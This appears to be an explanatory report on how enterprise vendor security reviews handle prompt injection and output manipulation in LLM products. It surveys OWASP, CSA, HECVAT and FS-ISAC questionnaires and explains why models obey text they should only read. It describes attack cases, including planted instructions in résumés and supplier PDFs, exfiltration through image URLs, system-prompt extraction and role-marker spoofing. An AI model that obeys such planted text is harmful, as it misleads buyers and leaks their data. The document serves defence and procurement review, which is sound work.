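# Prompt injection and output manipulation in enterprise security reviews of AI software

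## What is reviewed, and what the two attacks are

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Companies buy a lot of software that contains an LLM, such as assistants that summarise contracts, answer customers or search a firm's own files. Before buying or renewing, a careful buyer checks the supplier's security in a vendor security review, usually through a questionnaire and supporting documents. For AI products, the review now covers two kinds of attack. In prompt injection, text that reaches the model makes it act on instructions that the application's developer did not intend. In output manipulation, an attacker gets the model to give an answer the attacker chose, or output that harms the program or person receiving it. Attackers often manipulate output through prompt injection.

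The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes ranked lists of software risks. OWASP (2026) issued a new top ten for LLM applications in August, and prompt injection kept first place. The ranking reflects both recorded incidents and the judgement of practitioners. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

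### How an LLM application handles a request

In an invented example, a manufacturer buys an assistant for its purchasing department. The assistant reads the PDFs and emails that suppliers send, searches the manufacturer's internal files, recommends suppliers, and can send email. A purchaser asks it which of three bids for steel brackets to accept.

Before the model responds, the application assembles the text it will receive. This text usually begins with the vendor's instructions, which cover what the assistant is for, how it should answer, and which tools it may call. Developers call these instructions the system prompt, and the purchaser does not normally see them. SC Media's account of the 2026 OWASP list groups system prompts with tool descriptions and policy text as "hidden context". OWASP advises assuming that outsiders could discover this material, and therefore keeping passwords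 and access tokens out of it.

The purchaser's question comes next. The model's training did not include the three bids, so the application searches a document store for relevant passages and adds them to the text, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The instructions, the question and the passages make up the context, which is all the text the model gets for one answer. An ordinary question-and-answer product displays whatever the model generates from this context and does nothing further.

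The supplier assistant does more because it is an agent, an LLM application that chooses and carries out actions through tools such as email, search or a database. The model can output a request to run a tool. Ordinary program code then runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model generates again. This loop may repeat many times for a single question. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. The user registers a tool server, and the agent's host program collects the names and descriptions of its tools. The agent then picks a tool and calls it, and the server returns a free-form result, often after reading data from another source.

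When the assistant recommends a bid, its context may contain text from the vendor, the purchaser, three competing suppliers and whoever wrote the internal files. The model receives all of this text as one sequence of tokens and has no reliable way to tell instructions from material it should only read.

### Who controls what

Four parties matter in most reviews. The model developer trains the model and publishes documentation about it. The application vendor writes the system prompt, builds the retrieval system, connects the tools and decides what checks to run on the output. The buyer chooses which files and mailboxes to connect and which employees get access. The end user types the requests. Many vendors pay to use a developer's model, and they can change very little about the model itself, although they can change everything else in the application.

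Standards bodies divide the roles more finely. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) distinguishes model providers, application providers, AI customers, cloud providers and "orchestrated service providers", which run the platforms that connect models to a company's systems. Version 1.1 keeps this division, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026). Microsoft's general rule is based on tasks instead, and makes whoever performs a task responsible for its security.

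The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the industry project Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives the most detailed allocation of responsibility for prompts. It assigns an accountable party to each kind of text in the context. For a finished service like the supplier assistant, the assignments are as follows.

| Text in the context | Who writes it in the example | Who answers for it, according to CoSAI |
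|---|---|---|
| User's request | The purchaser | The customer |
| System prompt | The vendor | The application developer |
| Retrieved documents | Suppliers and the manufacturer's staff | The application developer |
| Tool-calling prompts | The vendor's software | The application developer |
| Built-in safety prompts | The model developer | The model provider |

The row for retrieved documents is awkward because it makes the vendor responsible for text that it did not write and has probably never seen. When a customer builds its own application on a rented platform, CoSAI marks this row "shared". The supplier who wrote the PDF is assigned no responsibility and usually has no contract with the vendor.

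CoSAI also works through a case in which a prompt injection gets past the safeguards of a customer-service chatbot and exposes personal data from a connected database. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is responsible for isolating one customer's processes from another's. The application developer is responsible for input checks and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach, and planning for incidents.

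This division of labour is sensible, but it does not in itself protect the buyer. CoSAI wants exactly one accountable party for each component, but a single injection can still involve four of them. The framework also leaves liability and remedies to law and contract, as CoSAI acknowledges, so a buyer who wants the vendor to pay for a leak has to get that into the agreement.

Accountability also shifts with the agent's independence. CoSAI grades agents from L0, which only provide information, to L5, which make decisions across several domains with human review only afterwards. If a purchaser must approve each email before it goes out, the supplier assistant is at about L2, where accountability for its behaviour has begun to move from the user to the application developer. If it sends routine emails alone and a person handles only the exceptions, it is nearer L4, where the provider of the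 agent platform shares the accountability. The same product could be at either level depending on one setting, so a reviewer has good reason to ask about it.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct injection, the person using the application types the hostile text. This matters most where the application can access more than its user can. For example, if the assistant searches the manufacturer's files with an administrator's permissions, a purchaser who gets it to quote the salary spreadsheet has bypassed an access control.

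In indirect injection, the hostile text is in an email, document, web page or tool result that the application later reads for someone else. In Zhang and colleagues' threat model, the user is honest and makes honest requests. The agent follows the user's intent, though instructions in tool responses may influence it. The tool server is benign but may pass along outside content without making it safe. Only the external data is untrusted. So the attack can work without anyone at the manufacturer or the vendor doing anything wrong.

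OWASP's early entry on prompt injection, *LLM01*, contains an example very close to the supplier assistant. An applicant uploads a résumé with planted instructions to describe the candidate as excellent. When someone in the company asks the model for a summary, it produces a favourable one whatever else the résumé contains. The planted text can be invisible to a human reader, as long as the software extracts it and the model processes it. A supplier could plant instructions in a PDF bid in the same way.

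Jailbreaking, by contrast, means getting a model to break its developer's rules on content, for example to produce instructions for making a weapon. Sources have used the two terms inconsistently for years. The same early OWASP entry gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct injection. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats the two as separate techniques, but notes that an attacker may jailbreak a model to get past safeguards against injection.

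A jailbreaker is normally the user, who wants text that the model developer has forbidden. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the planted instruction may not break any content rule. For example, "Recommend this supplier" is an ordinary business sentence. Zhang and colleagues point out that such text is hard to detect because it often looks harmless and becomes malicious only in the context of the model's task. A vendor's jailbreak test results therefore don't answer a reviewer's question about injection.

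Definitions also differ on whether prompt injection requires an attacker. In the 2026 OWASP account, as Infosecurity Magazine relays it, a legitimate user's input can count as prompt injection if it changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. For example, an employee might paste in an email thread that contains "please forward this to everyone", and the assistant might forward it. The safeguards are much the same with or without an attacker, but a vendor that counts "attacks" will report different numbers from one that counts "unintended behaviour".

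### Three meanings of output manipulation

"Output manipulation" has no standard definition. Security documents use it, or phrases close to it, for three different problems.

In one attack, the attacker steers what an answer says, as with the résumé. The software works normally and produces well-formed text, but harm results when a person believes it. In the purchasing department, the wrong supplier gets the contract, and there may be no technical trace of anything odd.

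Another problem is output that harms the system or person receiving it. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers applications that display, run or forward model output without checking it. If the application passes output to a system shell, an attacker may be able to run commands on the server. If a browser interprets the output as code, a script may run in the reader's session. Database queries written by the model can delete or expose records if the application runs them unchecked, and a marketing email built from model output can carry a phishing link to customers. OWASP reasons that a prompt can control the output, so an application that trusts the output in effect gives the prompt's author access to the systems behind it. It recommends treating the model like any other user and validating its output.

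The remaining use comes from OWASP's separate list for machine learning in general, which has an entry called the output integrity attack. Security Boulevard's *Reviewing the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 Risks* (2023) explains that the attacker gains access to a model's output and falsifies it. The model may have answered correctly before someone changed the answer on its way to the reader. Control tables from RAND, the research organisation, list this attack separately from prompt injection and insecure output handling (the older name for improper output handling). They match it with encryption in transit and with logs that reveal tampering. The controls partly overlap, since RAND also matches the output integrity attack with content filters and with checking output by ordinary program code, which defend against the other problems too.

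From here on, output manipulation means steering an answer or producing output that harms its recipient. It does not include tampering in transit, a real but old risk that reviewers already largely cover when they ask any software vendor about encryption and logging.

### Ways in and out of the supplier assistant

For the supplier assistant, the definitions come down to a short list of places where text enters and leaves.

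| Point | Who can put text there, or what receives it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In: request box | Employees | Direct injection |
| In: suppliers' PDFs | Any company that submits a bid | Indirect injection |
| In: incoming email | Anyone who knows the address | Indirect injection |
| In: internal files | Employees, and outsiders whose documents employees have saved | Indirect injection, perhaps months later |
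| Out: recommendation | The purchaser | A steered answer |
| Out: chat window | The purchaser's browser, which may load links and images | Harmful code, or data sent out in a web address |
| Out: outgoing email | Any recipient the tool permits | Data sent out, or a fraudulent message in the company's name |

People tend to miss that data can leave through the chat window, without an email tool. OWASP's early entry describes a web page with planted text that makes the model insert an image into its answer, with a summary of the conversation in the image's address. When the browser requests the image, it sends the summary to the attacker's server. Security teams call this exfiltration, which means moving data out of an organisation to a place an attacker can read.

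An attack needs a way into the software and a way out, and its severity depends on what the software can access in between. A sentence planted in a bid can tilt the recommendation by itself, but stealing the manufacturer's price history also requires the internal search and a channel to the outside world. Turning off outgoing email would remove one such channel but would not make the recommendation any safer.

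A reviewer can fill in much of this table from a product description. Zhang and colleagues tested a more formal version of this idea on 20 widely used tool servers with 177 tools between them. Their program read only the tools' published names, descriptions and input formats, and looked for paths by which outsiders' text could reach the model. It flagged 94 of the 95 tools that live testing confirmed as vulnerable. This result is encouraging for anyone who has to judge a product from documents, but it leaves out false alarms, which the method deliberately tolerates in order to miss fewer weaknesses. Also, "vulnerable" here means that hostile text can reach the model in usable form. Whether the model would then act on it depends on the model and the wording of the attack.

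### The steps of a vendor security review

Some organisations publish their review procedures. One of the most complete is *Security Third Party Risk Management* from GitLab, a software company that makes its internal handbook public.

The process starts at intake, when an employee files a purchase request and the company classifies the data that the vendor will handle. GitLab sorts data into four colours. Requests involving green or yellow data get security approval straight away, while those involving the more sensitive orange and red data lead to an assessment. According to Trinity College's *Third Party Vendor Risk Assessments*, staff first check whether the college already has a similar product, and a security review follows only if it does not. Intake deserves more care with an AI assistant than with most software. A requester who thinks of the assistant as a tool for reading supplier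 brochures may pick a low class because brochures are hardly secret, but the right class depends on everything the assistant can search.

The security team then sends a questionnaire and asks for evidence. For online services, GitLab asks for an independent attestation, preferably a SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an outside auditor describes the vendor's controls and tests whether they worked over a period. It also asks for proof of a recent penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in. CoSAI recommends that sellers of AI services also provide AI-specific documents where they apply: model cards (a developer's summary of a model's properties and limits), adversarial test results, and descriptions of how an agent behaves and how a person can override it.

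If the answers fall short of GitLab's standards, the team goes back to the vendor with more questions, and this can repeat. Vendors have their own staff to handle these questions. GitLab, which also sells software, lets customers upload their questionnaires to its online trust centre. UC Davis' *Supplier Risk Management* gives a four-week target for the university's assessments and recommends applying at least three months ahead. If a vendor does not supply enough information, the assessors may record a finding of "Insufficient Information".

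When GitLab's security reviewers find a problem, they report it to the business owner, the manager who wants the product. That manager either accepts the risk or drops the vendor. For the supplier assistant, this would be the head of purchasing, who needs to understand what a planted sentence in a bid could do.

An approval also expires. GitLab's assessments normally last 12 months, and UC Davis describes its own as "point-in-time". CoSAI recommends checking the autonomy level of any agent at L3 or above every quarter. New functions, new integrations and security incidents can each prompt GitLab to reassess a product before the 12 months are up, but only if someone tells the reviewers. If the vendor turns on email sending in the fourth month and nobody tells the reviewers, the manufacturer spends the other eight months relying on answers about a product that could not send email.

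## What security reviewers ask AI vendors, and why

Reviewers ask about what they fear, so their questionnaires are good evidence of buyers' concerns. They don't reliably show how often an attack happens or whether a defence works, because a committee can add a question without having seen the attack happen or the defence work. Several widely used questionnaires are public, and some address prompt injection much more directly than others.

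### The AI Controls Matrix

The most detailed public text is the AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Version 1.1, released in June 2026, has 247 control objectives, which are short statements of what an organisation should do. Virtualization Review reports that the package also includes the AI-CAIQ, a 320-question questionnaire that vendors can answer about themselves and buyers can use to assess a vendor.

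The alliance also publishes auditing guidelines, which are more informative than the controls. For example, the full text of the control on agents is "Establish security boundaries for agents," while the guidelines list what an auditor should inspect at the company that builds the application. Five controls matter most for injection and output manipulation. The control numbers below come from version 1.1. Some differ from those in version 1.0.3, so a reviewer with an older completed questionnaire should match controls by title.

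**Input validation (AIS-09).** The vendor should check input for hostile patterns and filter, change or block it where necessary. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to look for written procedures on attacks specific to AI, such as manipulative wording, injected code, unusual token sequences, and attacks in other languages or in images. The auditor also examines the filters, checks that the vendor keeps them up to date, and reads reports from red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. In the supplier assistant, the filter ought to scan the suppliers' PDFs as well as the purchaser's messages. But the control refers only to "input", so a vendor that filters only the purchaser's messages could truthfully answer yes.

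**Output validation (AIS-10)** applies the same checks to what the model produces. Auditors look for defences against improper output handling, including scripts that would run in a browser, and against "excessive agency" (harmful actions that an agent takes by itself). They also check that red-team findings led to changes. A filter can catch a script in an answer fairly reliably, but a recommendation tilted by a planted sentence is much harder to detect because it is ordinary business prose. The guidelines mention "adversarially manipulated content" but give no method for finding it.

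**Agent boundaries (AIS-11).** The auditor requests a list of the agent's roles, the APIs it can call and the actions it may take. For the supplier assistant, the list should show whether it can send email and to whom. The auditor also checks that ordinary software enforces these limits, for example with a filter that rejects any call not on the list. Logs should show attempts to use unapproved tools. The auditor also considers whether a person has to confirm actions in sensitive areas.

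**Sandboxing (AIS-13).** A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a tool can run without reaching the rest of the system. The auditor lists the product's tools and plugins, compares the list with the documentation and data-flow diagrams, and inspects a sample chosen by risk. The evidence includes limits on outgoing network connections and reports from testers who tried to break out of the sandbox. Sandboxing contains a tool that malfunctions or is compromised, but it does little to stop an attacker from misusing a permitted tool's normal functions. For example, a sandboxed email tool still sends email to any permitted address the model supplies.

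**Prompt differentiation (AIS-15).** The vendor should enable the model to "clearly distinguish" the user's instructions from data and from the system prompt, though probably no one can fully meet this wording with current models. The auditor checks whether special markers or message roles separate the parts of the context, and whether the vendor's server assembles them out of the user's reach. AIS-15 is the only one of the five for which the guidelines tell auditors to run attacks themselves. Auditors try to imitate the markers, disguise text with unusual encodings, and place instruction-like text in data fields.

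Most of the detail under AIS-15 concerns what users type. Auditors look at labels on input fields, help texts and the cleaning of user input. Under AIS-11, they check for measures that stop someone reprogramming an agent "through user inputs". Only one attack listed under AIS-15, instruction-like text in data fields, resembles an indirect injection. A vendor could do well on both controls with a product that nobody had tested against a PDF containing malicious instructions, so the manufacturer should ask for test results on retrieved documents and incoming email.

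None of the five control statements contains the words "prompt injection", but the guidelines use them under AIS-15 and several neighbouring controls. Under AIS-04, auditors check that developers consider injection when they plan for threats, and under AIS-07, auditors review the test cases or guardrails for it. Under AIS-08, it is listed with cross-site scripting among "client-side attacks", which is odd because an injection can arrive in a supplier's document. AIS-05 is probably the most useful to a reviewer. Under it, the auditor confirms that security tests cover prompt injection and exfiltration through model output, and that the vendor tracks the results and fixes the problems they find.

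The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) instructs auditors to check that a customer does not rely solely on its providers' audits, requires vendors to document their agent features, and has a process for reviewing vendors' changes, such as a new model version. Among the more ambitious guidelines, AIS-09 and AIS-10 call for customers to regularly run their own red-team exercises, designed around how they use the product. A bank may do this, but a manufacturer of steel brackets probably won't, which makes the vendor's documents even more important to the manufacturer.

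### Questionnaires for universities and finance

EDUCAUSE, an association for information technology in higher education, publishes the *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* (HECVAT), a free questionnaire that US colleges and universities send to technology vendors. Version 4, released in February 2025, added a section on AI. According to *HECVAT 4.0* (2025), a guide from SaltyCloud, which sells assessment software, 32 of the 321 questions are about AI.

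A vendor sees those 32 questions only if it reports that its product has AI features or will get them within 12 months. LiquidFiles, which sells file-transfer software without AI, answers no to this gateway question on its *HECVAT* page, so every row in the AI section becomes "Not Applicable". This is sensible for LiquidFiles, but a vendor that carelessly gave the same answer, perhaps because it thinks of its AI as a minor search feature, would also skip the whole section.

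For products with an LLM, the questions in SaltyCloud's summary cover the model's default privileges, the trust boundaries between the model, its data sources and its plugins, and human approval for sensitive or high-impact actions. Other questions cover whether harmful inputs are detected, AI activity is logged, and AI features can be switched off quickly. A vendor that answers "no" has to explain what safeguards it uses instead.

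HECVAT Pro, a site that explains the HECVAT questions in plain English, gives the default weights for several of them. Its *Default AI Permission Restrictions* covers whether the AI starts with minimal permissions and gains more only when it needs them, and its *Limiting Multiple LLM Plugin Calls* covers whether a single request can set off a chain of tools. Both questions have "critical" importance and a weight of 10. *User Input Validation for AI Systems*, also on the site, lists a "standard" question with a weight of 5. A college that keeps the defaults therefore gives a vendor twice as much credit for limiting what a misled model can do as for trying to stop hostile text from reaching it. These weights seem about right, because a filter has to recognise each new wording of an attack, while a missing permission blocks all of them.

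Colleges can change the weights. EDUCAUSE Review's *HECVAT 4* (2025) explains that an institution can mark items as "non-negotiable", which collects them in one place for the reviewer. Vendors need to complete the questionnaire only once a year and can send the same copy to every college.

Large companies, especially in finance and healthcare, often use the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG) from the membership organisation Shared Assessments. Shared Assessments (2026) announced in a press release that a new online format would replace the Excel workbook, with the same content. The organisation licenses the SIG to paying users, so outsiders know it mostly from descriptions. State of AI, a site about AI procurement, reports that the 2026 edition added a domain on AI governance in line with ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Mitratech's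 *Master the 2026 SIG*, an advertisement for a webinar, also stresses "AI Management Systems". These descriptions suggest that the SIG's AI questions focus more on policies and responsibilities than on attacks. They don't show whether any question mentions injection, but a buyer with a licence can check.

The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), through which financial firms exchange information about threats, published its *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* in 2024. Under the guide, the buyer first rates the purchase from 1 to 3 in five areas: the use case, business integration, confidential data, business resilience and potential for exposure. The highest single rating decides which of three sets of questions the vendor receives.

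Level 1 is for low-risk work such as research or education. Level 2 is for work where employees may put confidential data into prompts or the company may build the model's output into its processes. Level 3 is for customer-facing content and critical processes, and adds questions on topics including log management, security configuration and data-loss prevention. The supplier assistant would be at Level 2 because of its price data, or at Level 3 if the manufacturer considers purchasing a critical process.

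This is a reasonable way to save effort, but the levels depend on how the buyer uses the product and what data goes in, not on whether strangers can add text to what the product reads. A research assistant that browses the open web could qualify for the short questionnaire even though anyone with a website can put text in front of it. FS-ISAC's *Combating Threats and Reducing Risks Posed by AI* (2024), published the same month, has a section on prompt injection, so FS-ISAC knew about the attack at the time.

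### Which reviewers ask about injection by name

The *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025) from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organisation, is publicly available. It supplements the ACLU's general security review and applies only to products whose generative AI the customer can't switch off. Vendors must report whether the system has undergone "adversarial testing specific to its generative AI features" and describe its "prompt and output filtering procedures". The ACLU also asks whether it could filter its employees' prompts before they reach the vendor. This would mainly stop staff from sending out confidential data and would not block malicious instructions coming in. The questionnaire has six questions on security and eleven on training data, which suggests that the ACLU is at least as concerned about where a model's data came from as about someone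 hijacking the model.

The University of Illinois' *Cybersecurity, Large Language Model (LLM) Code Review Discussion Questions* are for the university's own developers and follow the OWASP list risk by risk. Under prompt injection, the security team asks "What is being done to detect prompt injection attempts?" and how the developers enforce privileged access. Under excessive agency, it asks "What dangerous actions can the LLM perform?" Any buyer could usefully ask a vendor the same question.

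The university's section on improper output handling is weaker. It describes the flaw correctly, but its questions are about the model's origin, filtering sensitive information, anonymising training data, and monitoring. None of them covers whether the application runs or displays model output unchecked, so a team could answer them all well and still have the flaw.

| Document | Who answers it | Does it name prompt injection? | Closest questions or checks |
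|---|---|---|---|
| AI Controls Matrix 1.1 | AI vendors and their customers | In the auditing guidelines, but in none of the five control statements above | Validation, agent limits, sandboxing, separating instructions from data |
| HECVAT 4 | Vendors to US colleges | Not in SaltyCloud's summary of the LLM questions; HECVAT Pro mentions it when explaining input validation | Default privileges, chains of tools, human approval |
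| SIG 2026 | Vendors to large companies | The question text is not public | AI governance |
| FS-ISAC guide | Vendors to financial firms | No, though the companion paper does | Information security, integration, logging |
| ACLU questionnaire | The ACLU's vendors | No | Adversarial testing, prompt and output filtering |
| University of Illinois questions | The university's own developers | Yes | Detection, privileged access, dangerous actions |

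In this small group, only the documents for auditors and developers name the attack. The questionnaires that procurement offices send vendors mostly cover privileges, filtering and testing in general terms.

A question about privileges works well without naming any attack, because the vendor can list the permissions and the buyer can check them in the product's settings. A question about input validation needs to name prompt injection, and preferably indirect injection. Otherwise, a vendor may tick "yes" while thinking only of checks on length and file type, which have been common in software for decades.

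### Why reviewers ask

Reviewers already have SOC 2 reports, penetration tests and encryption, but these mostly address other problems. *Understanding Generative AI and Prompt Injection Fundamentals*, from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms, explains that traditional security tries to keep intruders out, while prompt injection manipulates a system that already has legitimate access. Encryption doesn't help when the supplier assistant decrypts a price list normally and then puts it in the wrong email. The standard SOC 2 criteria do not mention prompt injection. A vendor may have its auditor test for it anyway, but a buyer can't assume this just because a report exists.

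Many buyers rely on compliance reports. Most colleges, for example, accept a recent SOC 2 Type 2 report as a "thorough and authoritative review", according to EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Corporations*. In a hypothetical scenario from Singh's *Certified Compliant, Demonstrably Vulnerable* (2026), an AI assistant passes its review on the strength of compliance certificates and a few test prompts, and weeks later an employee gets it to reveal its entire system prompt in casual conversation. The scenario illustrates how a certified product can still be vulnerable, but it isn't evidence of how often this happens. A more basic problem is that buyers may find it hard to tell from the outside whether a product uses an LLM at all, as the Cloud Security Alliance's *Revamping Third Party Vendor Assessments for the Age of Large Language Models* points out.

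Reviewers ask about privileges because the application acts with permissions the buyer has given it. HECVAT Pro warns vendors against confusing control over who may use the AI with control over what the AI may do once someone is using it. For example, a strong login for every employee restricts who can use an assistant, but doesn't prevent the assistant from searching files with an administrator's permissions.

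Outsiders can also add text to the material the application reads. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit, warned in a press release that the results could include stolen data, unauthorised access and disrupted operations (CIS, 2026). In *Prompt Injections*, the paper behind the release, CIS considers the threat to US state and local governments likely to be growing, partly because so many of them have adopted generative AI. A purchasing department has a similar problem, since it cannot easily stop accepting documents from outsiders.

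A successful attack usually hurts the buyer before the vendor. RockCyber's guide *Third Party AI Risk Assessment* says that in a leak, the buyer's customers are harmed first and the buyer pays for the breach. RockCyber is a consultancy that sells assessments, so it has an interest in saying this, but the argument is sound. The vendor may lose a customer or face a claim later, depending on the contract. FINRA adds that small firms typically use products whose security controls the vendor manages. These firms therefore depend most on the vendor's work, and they are also likely to have the fewest people who could check it.

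Finally, vendors add AI to products that buyers have already approved. In *We would like to enable Atlassians AI offerings but had security questions*, Vodila (2025) asked on a user forum for a HECVAT covering the new AI features of Atlassian, which makes workplace software, so that the information security team could vet the features before anyone turned them on. This example comes from one careful customer. Vetting the features first worked because they were off until the customer turned them on. If a vendor turns a feature on for everyone, the buyer needs to have already arranged to be notified. HECVAT's gateway question, which covers plans for the next 12 months, gives a college some warning, although a vendor's plans can change after it sends the form.

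### Where the law requires it

Few legal texts require a defence against this kind of attack. The clearest is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Its examples include poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. A planted instruction that changes an answer fits the general wording well, though the article doesn't use the term "prompt injection".

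The duty applies only to high-risk systems. Software that screens job applicants is generally high-risk, so the résumé attack from OWASP's example would matter legally as well as practically. An assistant that compares bids for steel brackets most likely isn't high-risk. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. A company that signs a three-year contract for applicant-screening software now will still be using it when the rules apply, so it has reason to ask how the vendor plans to comply. Version 1.1 of the AI Controls Matrix includes a mapping to the Act that can help reviewers find the relevant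 answers.

US state law has less to do with prompt injection. Colorado replaced its AI act in May 2026, before the original took effect. SaltyCloud describes the new duties, which start in 2027, as documentation and consumer notices. FINRA's page on prompt injection is educational and creates no new rule. For most purchases, then, reviewers ask about prompt injection because of the risk, and any obligation on the vendor has to come from the contract.

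### Do questionnaires reward good writing?

Critics of questionnaires object that they mostly measure how well a vendor writes. A reviewer reading a confident paragraph about layered defences can't tell whether it was written by an engineer, a salesperson or, now, software. Wolfia's *HECVAT, the security assessment higher education runs on* advertises software that drafts an answer for every row from the vendor's policies, audit reports and earlier responses. Wolfia says that one customer, Handshake, cut its questionnaire turnaround from five days to under two, and that 90 percent of the answers needed no edits. These figures come from the company selling the software, but fluent answers have probably become easier to produce. Fluency is therefore even weaker evidence of a vendor's security than it used to be.

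Reviewers are automating their side as well. In August 2026 EDUCAUSE (2026) held an online session on the uses and risks of generative AI for analysing HECVAT responses and writing follow-up questions. One risk is prompt injection. Like a supplier's bid, a completed questionnaire comes from an outside party with an interest in the result. If a reviewer uses an LLM to assess it, a dishonest vendor could plant instructions in it for the model to follow.

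Defenders of questionnaires can accept most of this criticism and still argue that a written answer establishes who is responsible, because it records what the vendor claimed and when. If the vendor says the assistant can't send email outside the company and it can, the customer can point to that specific claim in a dispute. The answer carries more weight if the contract refers to it.

Questionnaires also let reviewers request evidence, and several encourage it. The ACLU instructs vendors to indicate what evidence supports each response. EDUCAUSE's *How to Use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* tells reviewers to go back to the vendor when necessary information is missing. LiquidFiles, a vendor, urges reviewers to follow the links in its answers instead of accepting bare assertions. Wolfia's software cites a source for each answer it drafts, so a reviewer can ask to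 see the source. The guidelines for the AI Controls Matrix help because they name documents a vendor either has or lacks, such as completed threat models, logs of adversarial tests, and tickets for the weaknesses testers found.

The defence is convincing only for reviewers who make these requests. FS-ISAC built its workbook so that the answers produce no risk rating, which leaves the judgement to the institution. The critics are right about reviewers who only count the yeses, because that kind of review reveals very little. The wording of the request also matters. If the manufacturer asks whether the supplier assistant validates its inputs, the vendor can just say yes. If it asks for the latest test report on instructions planted in PDF bids, the vendor has to send one or admit in writing that it has none.

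## Theory: why models follow text they should only read

A vendor that gets this request for a test report may reasonably ask what result would count as a pass. For many software flaws the answer is zero successful attacks, because a known fix removes the flaw. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that prompt injection has no such fix and may never have one. The essay disputes the comparison behind the attack's name. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined "prompt injection" in 2022, took the term from SQL injection, according to *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025).

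### One database query and one prompt

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose the manufacturer has a web page where staff type a supplier's name to see its last price. A careless programmer builds the command by pasting whatever they type between two quotation marks:

`SELECT price FROM bids WHERE supplier = 'typed name'`

In SQL, quotation marks show where the name in this line starts and stops. Someone who types an extra quotation mark can end the name early, and the database then treats the rest of what they typed as part of the command. This attack, called SQL injection, can expose or alter the whole database.

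A parameterised query removes the flaw. The programmer sends the command with a placeholder for the name, `SELECT price FROM bids WHERE supplier = ?`, and sends the name separately. The database fixes the structure of the command before it inserts the name, so no character in the name can change that structure, and a malicious name matches no supplier.

Suppose the supplier assistant places the text of a PDF below the instruction "Summarise this bid and give its price and delivery time." *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this step as F(p‖d), where the model F runs on the prompt p joined to the data d. The vendor's program may store p and d separately, but the model receives one sequence of tokens and calculates which token is likely to come next. No parser has settled beforehand which words are commands. Such a parser would be hard to build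 because natural language, unlike SQL, has no grammar that separates code from data, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out. The database also only has to compare the name with other names, while the model has to use the meaning of the PDF to summarise it, so the PDF must be able to affect the output.

David C therefore calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks they can only reduce the risk with an LLM, and that LLMs may be unsuitable for systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after companies had spent years building SQL into their websites without defences, and David C fears that generative AI will follow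 the same pattern.

### Testing the argument

Models learn to follow instructions through next-token prediction, but training can also teach them which instructions to ignore, so next-token prediction alone does not prove that a model must obey a PDF. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) reports that providers deliberately train models to rank system and user text above tool output. Ordinary conversation data has a similar effect, because the assistant in it nearly always obeys the system prompt. Such training helps only partly, with Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) reporting improvements of 10 to 63 percent over baseline, depending on the benchmark, and a best success rate of around 95 percent.

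Vendors can also put role markers around each part of the context to label it as system, user or tool text. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, object that these markers are tokens too, so an attacker can include them in a document. Software can strip exact copies, but this gives limited protection because the markers only partly determine how a model treats text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) used probes, small classifiers fitted to a model's internal activity, to estimate how strongly the model treated each token as system text, and found that a token's position had more influence than its tag. Swapping the system and user tags did not change the model's behaviour, because the model treated the earliest text as a system prompt under either tag.

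Pant and colleagues also offer a proof that no method inside such a model can be guaranteed to prevent prompt injection. Across three tokenizers, 61.5 to 82.3 percent of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in ordinary user messages. A token enters the model as the same list of numbers whoever wrote it, so those numbers can't identify the author. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, any detector that must infer the author from the model's internal representations has a minimum error rate of ½ × (1 − D), where D measures how far the two kinds of text differ inside the model, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At D = 0.9, even the best possible detector would be wrong 5 percent of the time.

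The rest of the proof is that an attacker can write the same content in endlessly many ways, for example in another language, with odd characters, or with a meaningless suffix. Training covers a finite number of them, and nothing in the model's design forces it to treat the rest the same way.

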